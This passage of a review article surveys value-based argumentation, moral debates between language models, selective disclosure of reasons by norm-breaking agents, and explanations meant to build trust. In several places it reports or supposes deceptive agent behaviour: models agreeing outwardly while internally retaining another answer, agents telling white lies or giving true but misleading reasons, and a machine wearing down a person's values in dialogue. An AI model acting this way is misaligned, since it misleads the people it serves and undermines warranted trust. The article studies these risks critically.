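| Also avoiding guilt, at full weight | 2p + 1 | 2.5p | Cooperate, whatever p is |

In the first and last rows, the agent can choose without knowing anything about the other player. In the middle row, it still needs an estimate of p, which may depend on the other player's values. Evidence about the other player can also favour either choice there. For example, the agent's sister is more likely to cooperate, which favours defecting, but the agent may also care more about her money, which favours cooperating.

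Atkinson and Bench-Capon also sketch a dialogue between a player and an adviser. The adviser recommends cooperation, assuming that the player values both players' money equally. The player objects that this overvalues the other's money. The adviser replies that cooperation is still better if the other's money gets 70% of the weight of the player's own, and the player objects again. At half weight, the adviser has to add a condition about how likely the other is to cooperate, because once the weight falls below two-thirds, cooperation is no longer better at every probability. The adviser can therefore tell from the objections roughly how much weight the player gives the other's money, and that the difference from equal weight affects the advice.

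Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's offer. In their model, a proposer who values only money makes a low offer, while one who gives most weight to generosity or to the responder's contentment offers half. They tried only three simple value profiles and call the results preliminary.

### Joint reasoning by people and machines

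Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, proposes that dialogue could help to align machines with human values. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. People reason better together than alone if they share an interest in finding the truth or the right decision.
2. Powerful AI systems may achieve their operators' goals in ways that harm people, so human values have to inform their reasoning.
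3. Observing and questioning people is not enough to supply those values, because people don't always act ethically and are often unsure what is right.
4. In a joint dialogue, people would contribute values and the machine would contribute information and foresight.
5. Formal argumentation can support such a dialogue and compute which claims win.

The psychologists Sperber and Mercier provide the evidence that people reason better together. They argue that reasoning evolved for producing arguments and evaluating other people's, so a person alone tends to look for support for what they already believe, while a partner looks for mistakes. This evidence is about people, and it depends on the partners sharing an interest in the truth. People who doubt a machine's values can't assume that it shares this interest, and if it doesn't, its superior information could make it better at misleading them.

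The case against relying on observation is more convincing. Modgil imagines a system that tries to maximise human happiness and draws people into increasingly virtual lives. Their past behaviour may not show whether they would endorse this. In a dialogue, someone could object that real company matters even if people would be just as happy without it. But the dialogue might end as Coleman and Christie's did, with two rankings and no further argument. If the person gives way instead, the machine may have changed the person's values without learning anything from them. Modgil offers no test for whether the person has learned something or the machine has worn them down.

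The formal results Modgil cites show that, if participants make every relevant argument, a claim wins if and only if the statements made in the dialogue justify it. For dialogues that also dispute the ranking of values, he reports this only as a conjecture. These results don't depend on the participants' private beliefs, so a machine that withheld a consideration could still take part in a formally correct dialogue. Modgil also leaves open how to model participants who have limited time or leave premises unstated. His proposal gives people a good way to raise objections that a machine's designers missed, but people would need separate evidence that the machine is arguing in good faith.

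He saw weak language processing as a key obstacle in the short to medium term. Language models now argue in ordinary English, so researchers can observe debates between systems that emphasise different values.

### Moral debates between language models

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas. They took the dilemmas from a Reddit community whose members describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, and chose those on which commenters disagreed most. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers told the models to change their verdict if necessary, but not merely to reach consensus.

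In the *synchronous* protocol, the models gave their verdicts and explanations at the same time, read each other's, and tried again for up to four rounds. In the *round-robin* protocol they took turns, so later speakers read the earlier ones before giving any verdict. These are the results of the synchronous debates between pairs:

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
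|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The published percentages for Claude and Gemini add up to more than 100.)

The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. They measured similarity by dividing the number of values two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. Two sets of five with three in common score 3/7, or about 0.43. GPT-4.1 appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while the other two debaters, Claude and Gemini, appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. Value similarity rose by 30–60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, and by 6–17% in those that never reached consensus.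 When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts, they often adopted GPT's values of personal liberty.

The labels are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.64 against its own labels when it repeated the task, and 0.53 against a human judge on 100 samples. The researchers ran each experiment once, and note that newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

A 2026 revision of the study added 15,000 debates with open models, though these are not an independent replication. Like GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely changed its verdict, but it did not follow earlier speakers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more often than any other model, yet it failed to reach consensus about twice as often as the 70B version.

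### Persuasion or conformity

The rise in value similarity could come from the models agreeing on a verdict, even though it looks like persuasion by reasons. Each explanation has to support a verdict, and certain values suit certain verdicts. A model that switched to "the poster did nothing wrong" merely to agree would still have to justify that verdict, and would probably mention the poster's autonomy, as its opponent had.

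The round-robin debates give more reason for doubt. GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict after giving one, but it agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when it spoke second and only about 40% of the time when it spoke first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier verdict in a round multiplied the odds of GPT giving the same one by about nine. For Claude, earlier verdicts made almost no difference. GPT read its opponent's explanations under both protocols, so their content alone can't account for its behaviour. Perhaps it considered them more openly before committing to a verdict, or just followed the previous speaker.

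Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separate some of these causes using factual multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered each question. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer even when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of the 3,277 cases where it did not, the copy switched to another copy's answer after seeing only the answers. In another 487, it switched only when it also saw the reasoning; 166 of these switches were from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right.

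So about twice as many copies changed their answers without seeing any reasons as changed them only after seeing reasons. That can be sensible on a factual question, because several matching answers are some evidence of the truth, but they give much less reason to change a ranking of values. Some copies in the moral debates may also have reconsidered even without an opponent. This can explain little about GPT-4.1, which hardly changed at all, but it may matter for the other two models. Hao and colleagues found that the rate of change without peers ranged from 12% to 74% across models.

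A model can also agree outwardly while its internal state still reflects the view it gave up. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested four open models with questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. The researchers checked each model's internal state for the unstated intermediate step, Spain, using a technique that estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to produce. In three of the four models, copies that adopted the peers' answer still represented the original country much more strongly than an unrelated one. This was true of all four when the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer.

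Ni and Zou describe this as a represented premise, not a belief, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone while it answers "Rome". They tested small and medium-sized models on factual questions, so the result may not carry over to moral debate. But one of their findings resembles GPT-4.1's behaviour. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and 89% when it could not.

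A better test of persuasion would measure how a model judges new cases after the debate. In Bench-Capon's game, a player who declares that life outranks property has to respect that ranking for the rest of the exchange, but nothing in these debates commits a language model in this way. Suppose Gemini 2.0 Flash comes to agree with GPT-4.1 that a poster was entitled to refuse a relative's request. An experimenter could then keep the debate in Gemini's context and have it judge, on its own, several new dilemmas in which personal boundaries conflict with empathy. Gemini should favor boundaries more often than it did before the debate if GPT's reasons persuaded it, and about as often if it merely went along.

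## Choosing which reasons to disclose to another agent

The language models in these debates had no private information to protect, so they could give every reason they had. But when a program breaks a norm on its owner's behalf, others may sanction it unless it justifies itself, and the best justification may include something the owner wants to keep private, such as an illness. The program has to work out its reasons for breaking the norm and then decide which of them to disclose.

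### Reasons for breaking a norm

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that the values a norm serves give reasons both to follow it and to break it. In one of their examples, a town puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park, so that people there are safe. When someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards stop the ambulance. An agent whose designers have removed the forbidden action is as inflexible as the bollards, but one that knows what the norm is for can see that breaking it would now protect the people in the park.

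The method models the world as states linked by joint actions, each combining one action from every agent involved. Labels on each link record which values it promotes or demotes, and each label gives a reason for or against taking part in the joint action. Suppose a car in Britain, where the norm is to drive on the left, comes up behind a stationary obstacle. The values are the progress and safety of both drivers and the safety of pedestrians.

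| Action | With an oncoming car that can stop | With no oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down (complies) | The car hits the obstacle | The car hits the obstacle |
| Stop (complies) | The car makes no progress | The car makes no progress |
| Move to the right-hand lane (violates) | Only the other driver's progress suffers if they stop, but the cars collide if they don't | No value suffers |
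| Mount the pavement (violates) | Pedestrians are at risk | Pedestrians are at risk |

Bench-Capon and Modgil expect most drivers to stop when a car is coming. When none is coming, changing lanes is better than both complying and the other way of violating the norm. The values therefore help the agent decide how to break the norm as well as whether to. They also supply a short justification: the lane was blocked and nobody was coming.

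Other people may still reject the ranking of values behind a justification. For example, a driver who ranks their own progress above everyone's safety has a reason to pull out in front of oncoming traffic. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to use rankings that their society accepts, which designers could derive from court decisions or moral stories. A society may accept more than one ranking. In Aesop's fable, the ant puts justice above mercy when it refuses food to the grasshopper who sang all summer, while the father of the prodigal son puts mercy above justice.

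What an agent needs to disclose also depends on the response it wants. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *justification* as a reason the agent should not be sanctioned, and an *excuse* as a reason it could not have obeyed. A driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency has a justification. An activist who breaks a rule to change it needs to protest openly and accept the sanction. A taxi that speeds only to arrive sooner has no justification, and the best outcome for it is that nobody notices the speeding.

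### From the whole context to selected reasons

The simplest policy is to reveal everything relevant. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) simulates this policy with Poros, a framework for agents that decide whether to answer their owners' phones. Norms can conflict, as when a relative calls urgently during a meeting. A Poros agent that answers tells the people nearby who called and how urgent the call was. Those people's agents work out what they themselves would have done in that context and sanction the answering agent accordingly.

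The researchers compared Poros with agents that follow fixed norms and with agents that learn only from sanctions. In a society of 1,000 agents with dense social ties, these were the results:

| Agents | Actions that others saw as complying with norms | Social experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norms | 52.7% | 0.56 |
| Learning from sanctions | 63.5% | 1.21 |
| Poros | 83.2% | 2.19 |

Social experience combines the payoffs of the person called, the caller and the people nearby. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring. In the two comparison societies, a person in a library loses 1 point whenever someone answers a phone call, but in Poros they gain 1 point if their own agent would have answered too. The researchers assumed that a good reason turns a disturbance into a benefit, but a real person might understand the reason and still be disturbed. The higher approval is easier to believe,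 since neighbours who know about an emergency can approve of exceptions to a fixed norm. In a society where agents gave extra weight to their neighbours' payoffs, approval reached only 48.4% with Poros and 41.3% without it, because the agents ignored calls they should have answered.

Poros agents always reveal their context, and Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that this threatens privacy. An agent can reveal less by sending only the decision rule it applied. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, found that agents that learned explicit rules withheld 19.7% of their contextual properties on average, with social experience and approval similar to those of Poros agents.

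Even a rule can include private information. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) imagine that Bella comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic. There is no infection risk, and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella mentions only that the surroundings are safe, and Alice accepts this. Their framework, Exanna, automates this kind of selection.

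### How Exanna builds and checks a rationale

An Exanna agent learns rules of the form "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask". A genetic algorithm creates new rules by combining old ones and by adding or removing conditions. Each rule predicts a reward p, and after receiving the actual reward r, the agent adjusts the prediction:

$$p \leftarrow p + \beta\,(r - p)$$

The learning rate β is 0.1, so a rule that predicted a reward of 0.5 and earned 1 will predict 0.55 next time. Rules that predict accurately gain *fitness*. If a general rule predicts better than a more specific one, the general rule replaces it. The rewards include other agents' sanctions, so the rules reflect what others will tolerate as well as what the agent values.

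To build a rationale, the agent collects the rules that match its situation and recommend the action it chose, then merges their conditions. It leaves out rules that recommended the opposite action, so the observer doesn't learn what counted against the choice. Merging also hides how strong each reason was. In one of the researchers' examples, the presence of Bella's health-minded colleague is a condition in a rule for wearing a mask, with fitness 0.8, and in a rule for not wearing one, with fitness 0.2. If Bella leaves her mask off, only the second rule contributes to her rationale. Her colleague's concern for health then appears among her reasons for not wearing a mask, although it counted mainly in favour of wearing one.

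The agent then removes each private condition that relates to neither its own values nor the observer's. In the mask example, infection risk relates to health and a personal preference about masks relates to freedom:

| Actor and observer | Infection risk | Preference about masks |
|---|---|---|
| Both value health | Sent | Withheld |
| Both value freedom | Withheld | Sent |
| One values health, the other freedom | Sent | Sent |

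The result depends on how the designer links conditions to values. Exanna withholds Bella's reason because it treats her dislike of masks as a matter of freedom. But eczema is a health condition, and if the designer had linked it to health, the same algorithm would have disclosed it to Alice.

Finally, the observer tests the rationale by asking whether it would have acted the same way. It adds the private information it has received to its own beliefs, finds all of its rules that now apply, and works out the best action under each. It accepts the rationale if any of these actions matches what the actor did, even if its other rules lead to different actions. The printed algorithm is therefore more lenient than the question implies.

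### The mask-wearing simulation

Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents moving between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half the agents valued only health and half valued only freedom, defined here as following one's own preference. When two agents met, each decided whether to wear a mask, sent a rationale and sanctioned the other. The researchers compared three societies. Share-All agents revealed all their information, Share-Rules agents revealed the rules they had applied, and Exanna agents revealed the filtered rules. Each simulation was run 10 times for 30,000 steps.

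| Average result | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Proportion of private information withheld | 0 | About 0 | 0.25 |

Acceptance rose by only two percentage points, and the statistics for that rise look wrong. The results table gives the same two effect sizes, 1.80 and 3.11, for both acceptance and social experience. Each effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the comparison society's standard deviation. The rounded acceptance figures give effect sizes of about 1 against Share-All and 2 against Share-Rules, so the printed values probably belong to social experience alone. The researchers also report p-values below 0.001 for acceptance, but the rounded figures suggest roughly 0.04 and 0.01.

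In a second set of five runs, each agent gave 0.7 of the weight to its main value and 0.3 to the other. Acceptance was 63.2% with Exanna, 60.8% with Share-All and 59.5% with Share-Rules, but the difference between Exanna and Share-All was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Social experience was again clearly higher with Exanna, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for the other two, so Exanna's advantage in social experience is better supported than its advantage in acceptance.

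At least some of the improvement seems to have come from agents giving in to objections rather than from observers accepting their reasons. Exanna agents at first received more negative sanctions than agents in the other societies, then learned to depart from their own goals. The change came mainly from the freedom-loving agents, whose average departure from their goals rose from 0.06 to 0.09. Their payoff for their own actions fell from 0.96 to 0.94, while health-minded observers became better off.

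The simulation doesn't support Bella's story either. In it, a rule counts as a norm once more than 90% of agents adopt it. In all three societies, one such norm was to wear a mask in Bella's situation, where an agent faces no infection risk, prefers not to wear a mask, and meets a health-minded colleague at the office.

The privacy score of 0.25 follows almost directly from the filter. If health-minded and freedom-loving agents meet at random, half of all meetings are between agents of the same type. Exanna withholds one of the two private conditions (infection risk or preference) in those meetings and neither in the rest, so it withholds a quarter of them on average. Yet an agent is most likely to have to justify itself when it meets an agent with different values, and its owner may most want discretion then.

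Exanna agents also know each other's types, and therefore each other's values, before they communicate. This makes the filter easy to apply, but it assumes the agents have already solved the problem of communicating values. An agent that had to guess another agent's type could withhold the one condition that would have persuaded that agent. Tzeng and colleagues list this knowledge and the restriction to two values among their simplifying assumptions.

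### Accepted rationales can be false

No agent in the simulation lies, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether observers can detect lies. They probably couldn't, because if an actor falsely reports that there is no infection risk, the observer copies the claim into its beliefs and then judges the actor by it. An agent that learns from sanctions would have an incentive to report whatever observers accept. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that future agents might tell white lies to protect privacy, such as saying that the owner's son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation.

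Slavkovik and colleagues add a check by an institution, which records each violation and accepts a justification only if it is relevant, consistent with the agent's account, and not contradicted by reliable evidence such as sensor logs. The institution grants a waiver for a valid justification only if its policy allows one, and the violation stays on record either way. They have not implemented the design. It should catch a taxi that invents an emergency when its passenger's records contradict the claim, but a claim about a private preference could pass because there is no evidence to check it against. Even a true claim may not be the reason the agent acted as it did, and a separate test is needed to establish that.

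Checking also conflicts with privacy, because the taxi may have to show the passenger's medical details to avoid a fine. But the taxi could send the evidence only to the institution and tell other road users just that there was an emergency. Tzeng and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent might share sensitive information with a healthcare provider but not with others.

### True reasons can mislead

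Suppose Bella gives health a weight of 0.7 and freedom 0.3, as the health-minded agents do in the second set of runs, and that health gives her no reason to prefer either option when there is no infection risk. Her preference then determines her choice, scoring −0.3 for wearing a mask and 0.3 for going without. But Exanna treats her and Alice as two health-minded agents, so it withholds the preference and sends only "no risk".

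That statement is true, but it removes an objection to going without a mask and gives no reason to do so. Alice may conclude that Bella doesn't mind either way, and so expect her to agree if asked to wear one as a small favour, worth 0.2 to Bella. Bella will refuse, because she would lose 0.6 by wearing a mask. This couldn't happen in the main simulation, because each agent gave no weight to the value behind the withheld condition.

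An agent would mislead more if it chose which reasons to disclose using only the observer's values. It could tell health-minded colleagues that the risk is low and freedom-loving ones that it dislikes masks, and each group would think that the agent shared their priorities. Nobody could learn the agent's own values from what it said. Exanna avoids this by also keeping the conditions that relate to the actor's values, which is why it withholds nothing when the two agents' values differ.

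Bella could avoid misleading Alice without mentioning eczema by saying that there is no risk and that she also has a private reason for not wearing a mask. Alice would then know that wearing a mask has some drawback for Bella, and that she can't work out how large it is.

An agent can also choose which reasons to give based on the question it is asked. Slavkovik and colleagues describe activists who post images of female nipples on a platform that bans them as explicit content. The activists want the rule changed, partly for public health, since such images help to teach breast self-examination. In the researchers' model, each reason counts only in a comparison between two options. Public health, pressure for reform and openness all favour an open protest over obeying the ban, but only the last two favour it over posting the images quietly. The model uses these comparisons to choose an action.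 An agent could also use them to decide which reasons to disclose, so that its selection wouldn't depend on what the listener wants to hear. It would give all three reasons to someone who asks "why not just obey?" but leave out public health if asked "why not post quietly?"

### Language-model agents

Exanna's filter follows a fixed rule, so an agent withholds the same conditions however freely others share theirs. Agents built on language models may be less consistent. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that they become more likely to reveal sensitive information after seeing their peers reveal some. The paper interprets this through *contextual integrity*, a theory that defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its context. On this account, an agent can understand its task and still leak a secret, because its peers' behaviour changes what seems appropriate to share.

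When agents exchange justifications, each justification is also an example of disclosure that other agents may follow. If one assistant explains a missed meeting by mentioning its owner's illness, the next may reveal more about its own owner than it would have alone. Testing each agent separately would miss this effect. A designer could put the disclosure filter in ordinary code outside the model, where other agents' behaviour can't influence it. But Exanna's filter works on labelled conditions such as "preference: no mask", so a filter like it might miss an illness that an assistant reveals in ordinary English by mentioning a weekly clinic appointment.

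## Explaining an agent's values to people

The care robot that warned its patient had ten arguments about what to do. The patient probably wants to know why it threatened to report her instead of reminding her again. The ten arguments don't explain this, because none of them is about reminding her. An answer such as "clause 7 prefers the consequences of warning" would also mean nothing to her.

A person needs an explanation of a robot's choice that is short, uses words she knows and covers why the robot didn't choose the option she expected. A review by Miller, which *AgentSpeaX* cites, found that people's explanations are mostly *contrastive*, meaning they answer "why this rather than that?" She also needs a way to object, because the robot may be wrong about what matters to her.

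### Reading reasons off a goal tree

In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues start from how people explain their actions to each other. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people give three kinds of reason for an action: desires, beliefs and *valuings*. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. It is more specific than a value. For example, preferring shop coffee to kitchen coffee is a valuing, and quality is the value behind it.

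The method works for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which pursue goals by choosing among ready-made plans according to what they currently believe. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had already built a model in which such an agent takes its user's value priorities into account. *Why Bad Coffee?* adds a way to explain the agent's choice.

Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. He cares most about quality, then money, then distance. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. Ann has good coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only when she is there. The shop sells very good coffee. The agent stores all this as a *goal tree*, with "get coffee" at the top, the three options below it, and a sequence of actions under each option. When someone asks why Jo paid at the shop, the program follows the tree down to that action and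 collects reasons on the way.

| Kind of reason | Where the program finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | A goal above the action | I wanted to get shop coffee |
| Belief | The condition that made the chosen option possible, and the failed conditions of other options | I had money, and Ann was not in her office |
| Valuing | A comparison with each option that was possible but not chosen | I prefer shop coffee to kitchen coffee |
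| Link | A later action that this one makes possible | I needed to pay in order to get the coffee |

If Jo had gone to Ann's office first and found that she had just left, the program would add that he tried to get coffee there and failed.

The valuing in the table doesn't show how Jo compares shop coffee with Ann's, because Ann was out. A listener therefore learns only those of his priorities that were relevant in that situation.

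A second program puts the reasons into English, but it doesn't always mention a choice's drawbacks. If Jo picks the kitchen, it can report that he accepted poorer coffee, although quality matters most to him, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. In another example, quality and price matter equally and Jo picks the shop. The program reports that the shop is better on quality and distance but omits that the shop is the only option that costs money, which a thrifty listener would most want to know.

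### What people preferred

The researchers first tested the idea with 109 people recruited online. Each participant read about Jo's choice and ranked five explanations of it. Two explanations ranked above the rest. One combined a valuing with a belief ("This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"), and the other made a specific comparison ("This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"). In two of the three groups, participants preferred the combination to the comparison.

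The bare claim "This is the best possible coffee available" ranked last in two groups. It ranked higher in the group that saw Jo go to the shop, where it was a good explanation. Evidently, mentioning a value is not enough, and people also want to know how the options differed on that value.

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a second survey, mostly of students. Participants imagined that a phone assistant called SAM had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home. They ranked five explanations made from different combinations of the four kinds of reason. The researchers estimated how much each kind changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation.

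| Kind of reason included | Change in the odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | +1002.3% | 11.0 |
| Belief | +127% | 2.3 |
| Desire | +71.6% | 1.7 |
| Link | −68.65% | 0.3 |

The favourite explanation contained valuings and beliefs. It was longer than two of the others, so people did not simply choose the shortest. The figure for links is less certain because the only explanation with a link was also the longest. The estimates imply that people would have liked a combination of valuings, beliefs and desires even better, but none of the five explanations had that combination.

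Both surveys measured what people liked to read, but didn't test whether participants could use an explanation to predict the agent's next choice. Making such predictions possible is one of the main reasons for stating values.

### "Why this instead of that?"

Full explanations quickly become long. When Jo fetches his own staff card to use the kitchen, the full explanation contains six reasons, including that Ann is out and that he prefers the kitchen to the shop on this occasion. Suppose someone asks why he took his own card instead of borrowing a colleague's. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) removes every reason that applies equally to both options, leaving only that Jo had his card and that he prefers using his own. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program keeps any reason that would answer the question for at least one possible alternative. *Ex-Plan*,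 by Davies and Esfandiari, similarly answers such questions from a record of what the agent did.

In 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons. Winikoff then showed people six scenarios, three with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. He analysed the answers of 104 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently about trust.

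Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones; for the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But the medians without any explanation were 3.33 and 3.5, and trust did not differ significantly from this with either kind of explanation. (In this second comparison, the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations.) In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

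The evidence that contrast helps people understand is weak. People reported better understanding in only one of six scenarios, with a p-value of 0.04. Six independent tests would produce at least one result like that by chance about a quarter of the time.

When asked directly, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one of the latter, the contrastive explanation said why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Winikoff suggests that someone who had never thought of tossing may have wondered whether the pancake was ready, which the filter had removed from the explanation. He recommends letting people name the alternative themselves. The care robot's patient would then get an answer about the second reminder, if the robot's designers let it compare options it had no argument for.

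### ELVIRA and the shared photo

In the coffee example, only Jo's values matter. A group photo on a social network involves the values of everyone in it, although the person who uploads it usually decides who can see it. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) describes an assistant for people who disagree about who should see a photo. Each person has an agent, and the agents look for one audience that suits them all. ELVIRA takes Schwartz's four broad groups of values and translates each into something that could matter to a person sharing a photo.

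| Group of values | An audience promotes it if | Wording for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | It is a new compromise that nobody had proposed | Everyone compromises the same |
| Conservation | It is the most private option | Everyone's privacy is preserved |
| Self-transcendence | It is what another person wanted | You make others happy |
| Self-enhancement | It is what the user wanted, or benefits them more | You get your way |

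Each agent gives every possible audience for the photo two scores on its user's behalf. The utility score depends on who can see the photo and how close they are to the user. The value score goes up by 4 points if the audience promotes the user's most important group of values, 3 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth, and goes down by the same amounts for groups the audience demotes. The agent multiplies the two scores. ELVIRA then adds up the results for all users and argues for the audience with the highest total, using a version of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme and critical questions.

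Multiplying utility by the value score can rank audiences wrongly when utility is negative. In the 2021 version, an audience with negative utility and a negative value score got a positive overall score. A longer account, *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), fixes that case but not a related one. Suppose two audiences each have a utility of −2 for a user, but one fits the user's values (a value score of 4) and the other goes against them (−2). Under the corrected formula they score −8 and −4, so the agent favours the one that goes against the user's values. An agent that bases its explanation on these scores could then tell the user that the recommendation suits their values when a better one was available.

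The researchers tested the explanations on 64 people, using 192 imagined conflicts. Participants first filled in Schwartz's value questionnaire, then compared a recommendation without reasons, one that listed its benefits, and one that contrasted it with what they had asked for. They rated both explanations above the bare recommendation on every question, with no overall difference between the two. People seemed to prefer the list of benefits when they had got what they asked for and the contrast when they had not, but this difference was significant for only one question, and only when they had got their choice. The final version of ELVIRA still chooses between the two explanations on this basis.

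In a second study, Mosca and Such assigned 335 people to ELVIRA or to one of three other systems, which considered only utility, considered only values, or let the uploader decide, as on Facebook. People were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of the utility-based and Facebook-style systems, though the effects were small (0.18 and 0.25). Acceptance did not differ significantly overall between ELVIRA and the system that considered only values. People also found ELVIRA's explanations more satisfying. But the other systems were modelled on ones that, the researchers say, mostly don't give explanations, so this result shows that people like being given reasons without showing that they like reasons based on values in particular. People also saw each recommendation together with its explanation, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

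Satisfying explanations can be wrong, as the researchers' own example shows. Alice, Bob and Charlie want different people to see a photo. ELVIRA recommends a compromise and can tell Alice that it preserves everyone's privacy and that she would get her way. But the compromise excludes two people Alice wanted to include, and includes one person Charlie wanted to exclude and one Bob wanted to exclude. The explanation is friendlier than "promotes conservation and self-enhancement", but the calculation doesn't fully support it.

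### Shared values and trust

If people trust those who share their values, an agent that states its values might gain trust from people who agree with them. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tested this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* with 89 people aged 22 to 32 at Delft University of Technology. Participants filled in Schwartz's values questionnaire, then imagined rescuing a hostage from a building with advice from five software agents. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. The rest of each agent's advice reflected a different pair of the participant's values, from the two most important to the two least important. For example, an agent whose advice reflected security and self-direction recommended handing the kidnapper to the police but let the participant choose the equipment.

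Participants did not perceive the agents as intended. They rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, even though the first expressed their top two values. The researchers suggest that security and stimulation may matter more in a hostage rescue than in someone's life generally, or that participants read different values into the advice than its writers meant, even though three researchers had revised the wording three times. Either would make it harder for an agent to convey its values in a sentence or two.

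Mehrotra and colleagues compared participants' trust in an agent with how similar they thought its values were to their own. The two were moderately correlated (Kendall's τ = 0.46), and similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. More than 72% of participants chose to take along the agent they had ranked highest for both trust and similarity. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

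Because the attempt to control similarity failed, these figures don't show that similar values caused the trust. Participants who liked an agent's advice may have rated it higher on both similarity and trust. The researchers also gave all the agents the same factual knowledge so that competence would not affect the comparison. Competence may matter more outside the laboratory.

### When trust is warranted

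The five Delft agents were a chatbot showing sentences that the researchers had written. They had no values, yet people trusted some of them much more than others. Trust in an agent's values is *warranted* when the agent will act on the values for which a person trusts it, so this trust was not warranted. Mehrotra and colleagues warn against both too much trust and too little, but their experiment could measure only how much people trusted the agents.

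Winikoff's study has a similar limit. The pancake robot and the drone behaved correctly, so more trust was the better result. An explanation that would make people trust even a faulty robot would do just as well in such a study. Winikoff speculates that confidence was low after full explanations because they were long and complex. The same low confidence might be useful if the robot sometimes made mistakes.

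Some of people's trust in an agent also has little to do with its explanation. In the SAM survey, respondents' trust in the assistant correlated at 0.46 with their general trust in technology, which they had reported before reading about SAM. In Winikoff's study, the correlations were 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

An experimenter could test warranted trust with the two meal planners, which choose the same dinner until pizza is discounted. Participants would read each planner's explanation, predict what it will cook on the day of the discount, and decide whether to let it shop for them. A good explanation should make a health-minded family trust the health-first planner more and the thrift-first planner less. None of these experiments included such a comparison.

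### Letting people answer back

In explaining the bus ticket, SAM said that the bus is faster, "and I believe that is the most important factor for you". This tells users what SAM assumes they value most, so a user who walks home for the exercise can see the mistake. But the survey gave participants no way to reply.

When a robot infers a person's objectives from their behaviour, the person usually can't see what it has concluded. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) propose that the robot explain its current beliefs about those objectives as it learns, so that the person can give more useful feedback. Their framework is exploratory and untested.

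*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which each participant directed a team of simulated scout robots that had several goals. Only the participant knew how important each goal was. The robots proposed actions, explained them, and used the participant's responses to revise their estimate of the priorities. The researchers concluded that people and robots can reach a shared understanding in real time. However, the experimenters supplied the priorities, so participants didn't have to work out their own, which is often the harder part.

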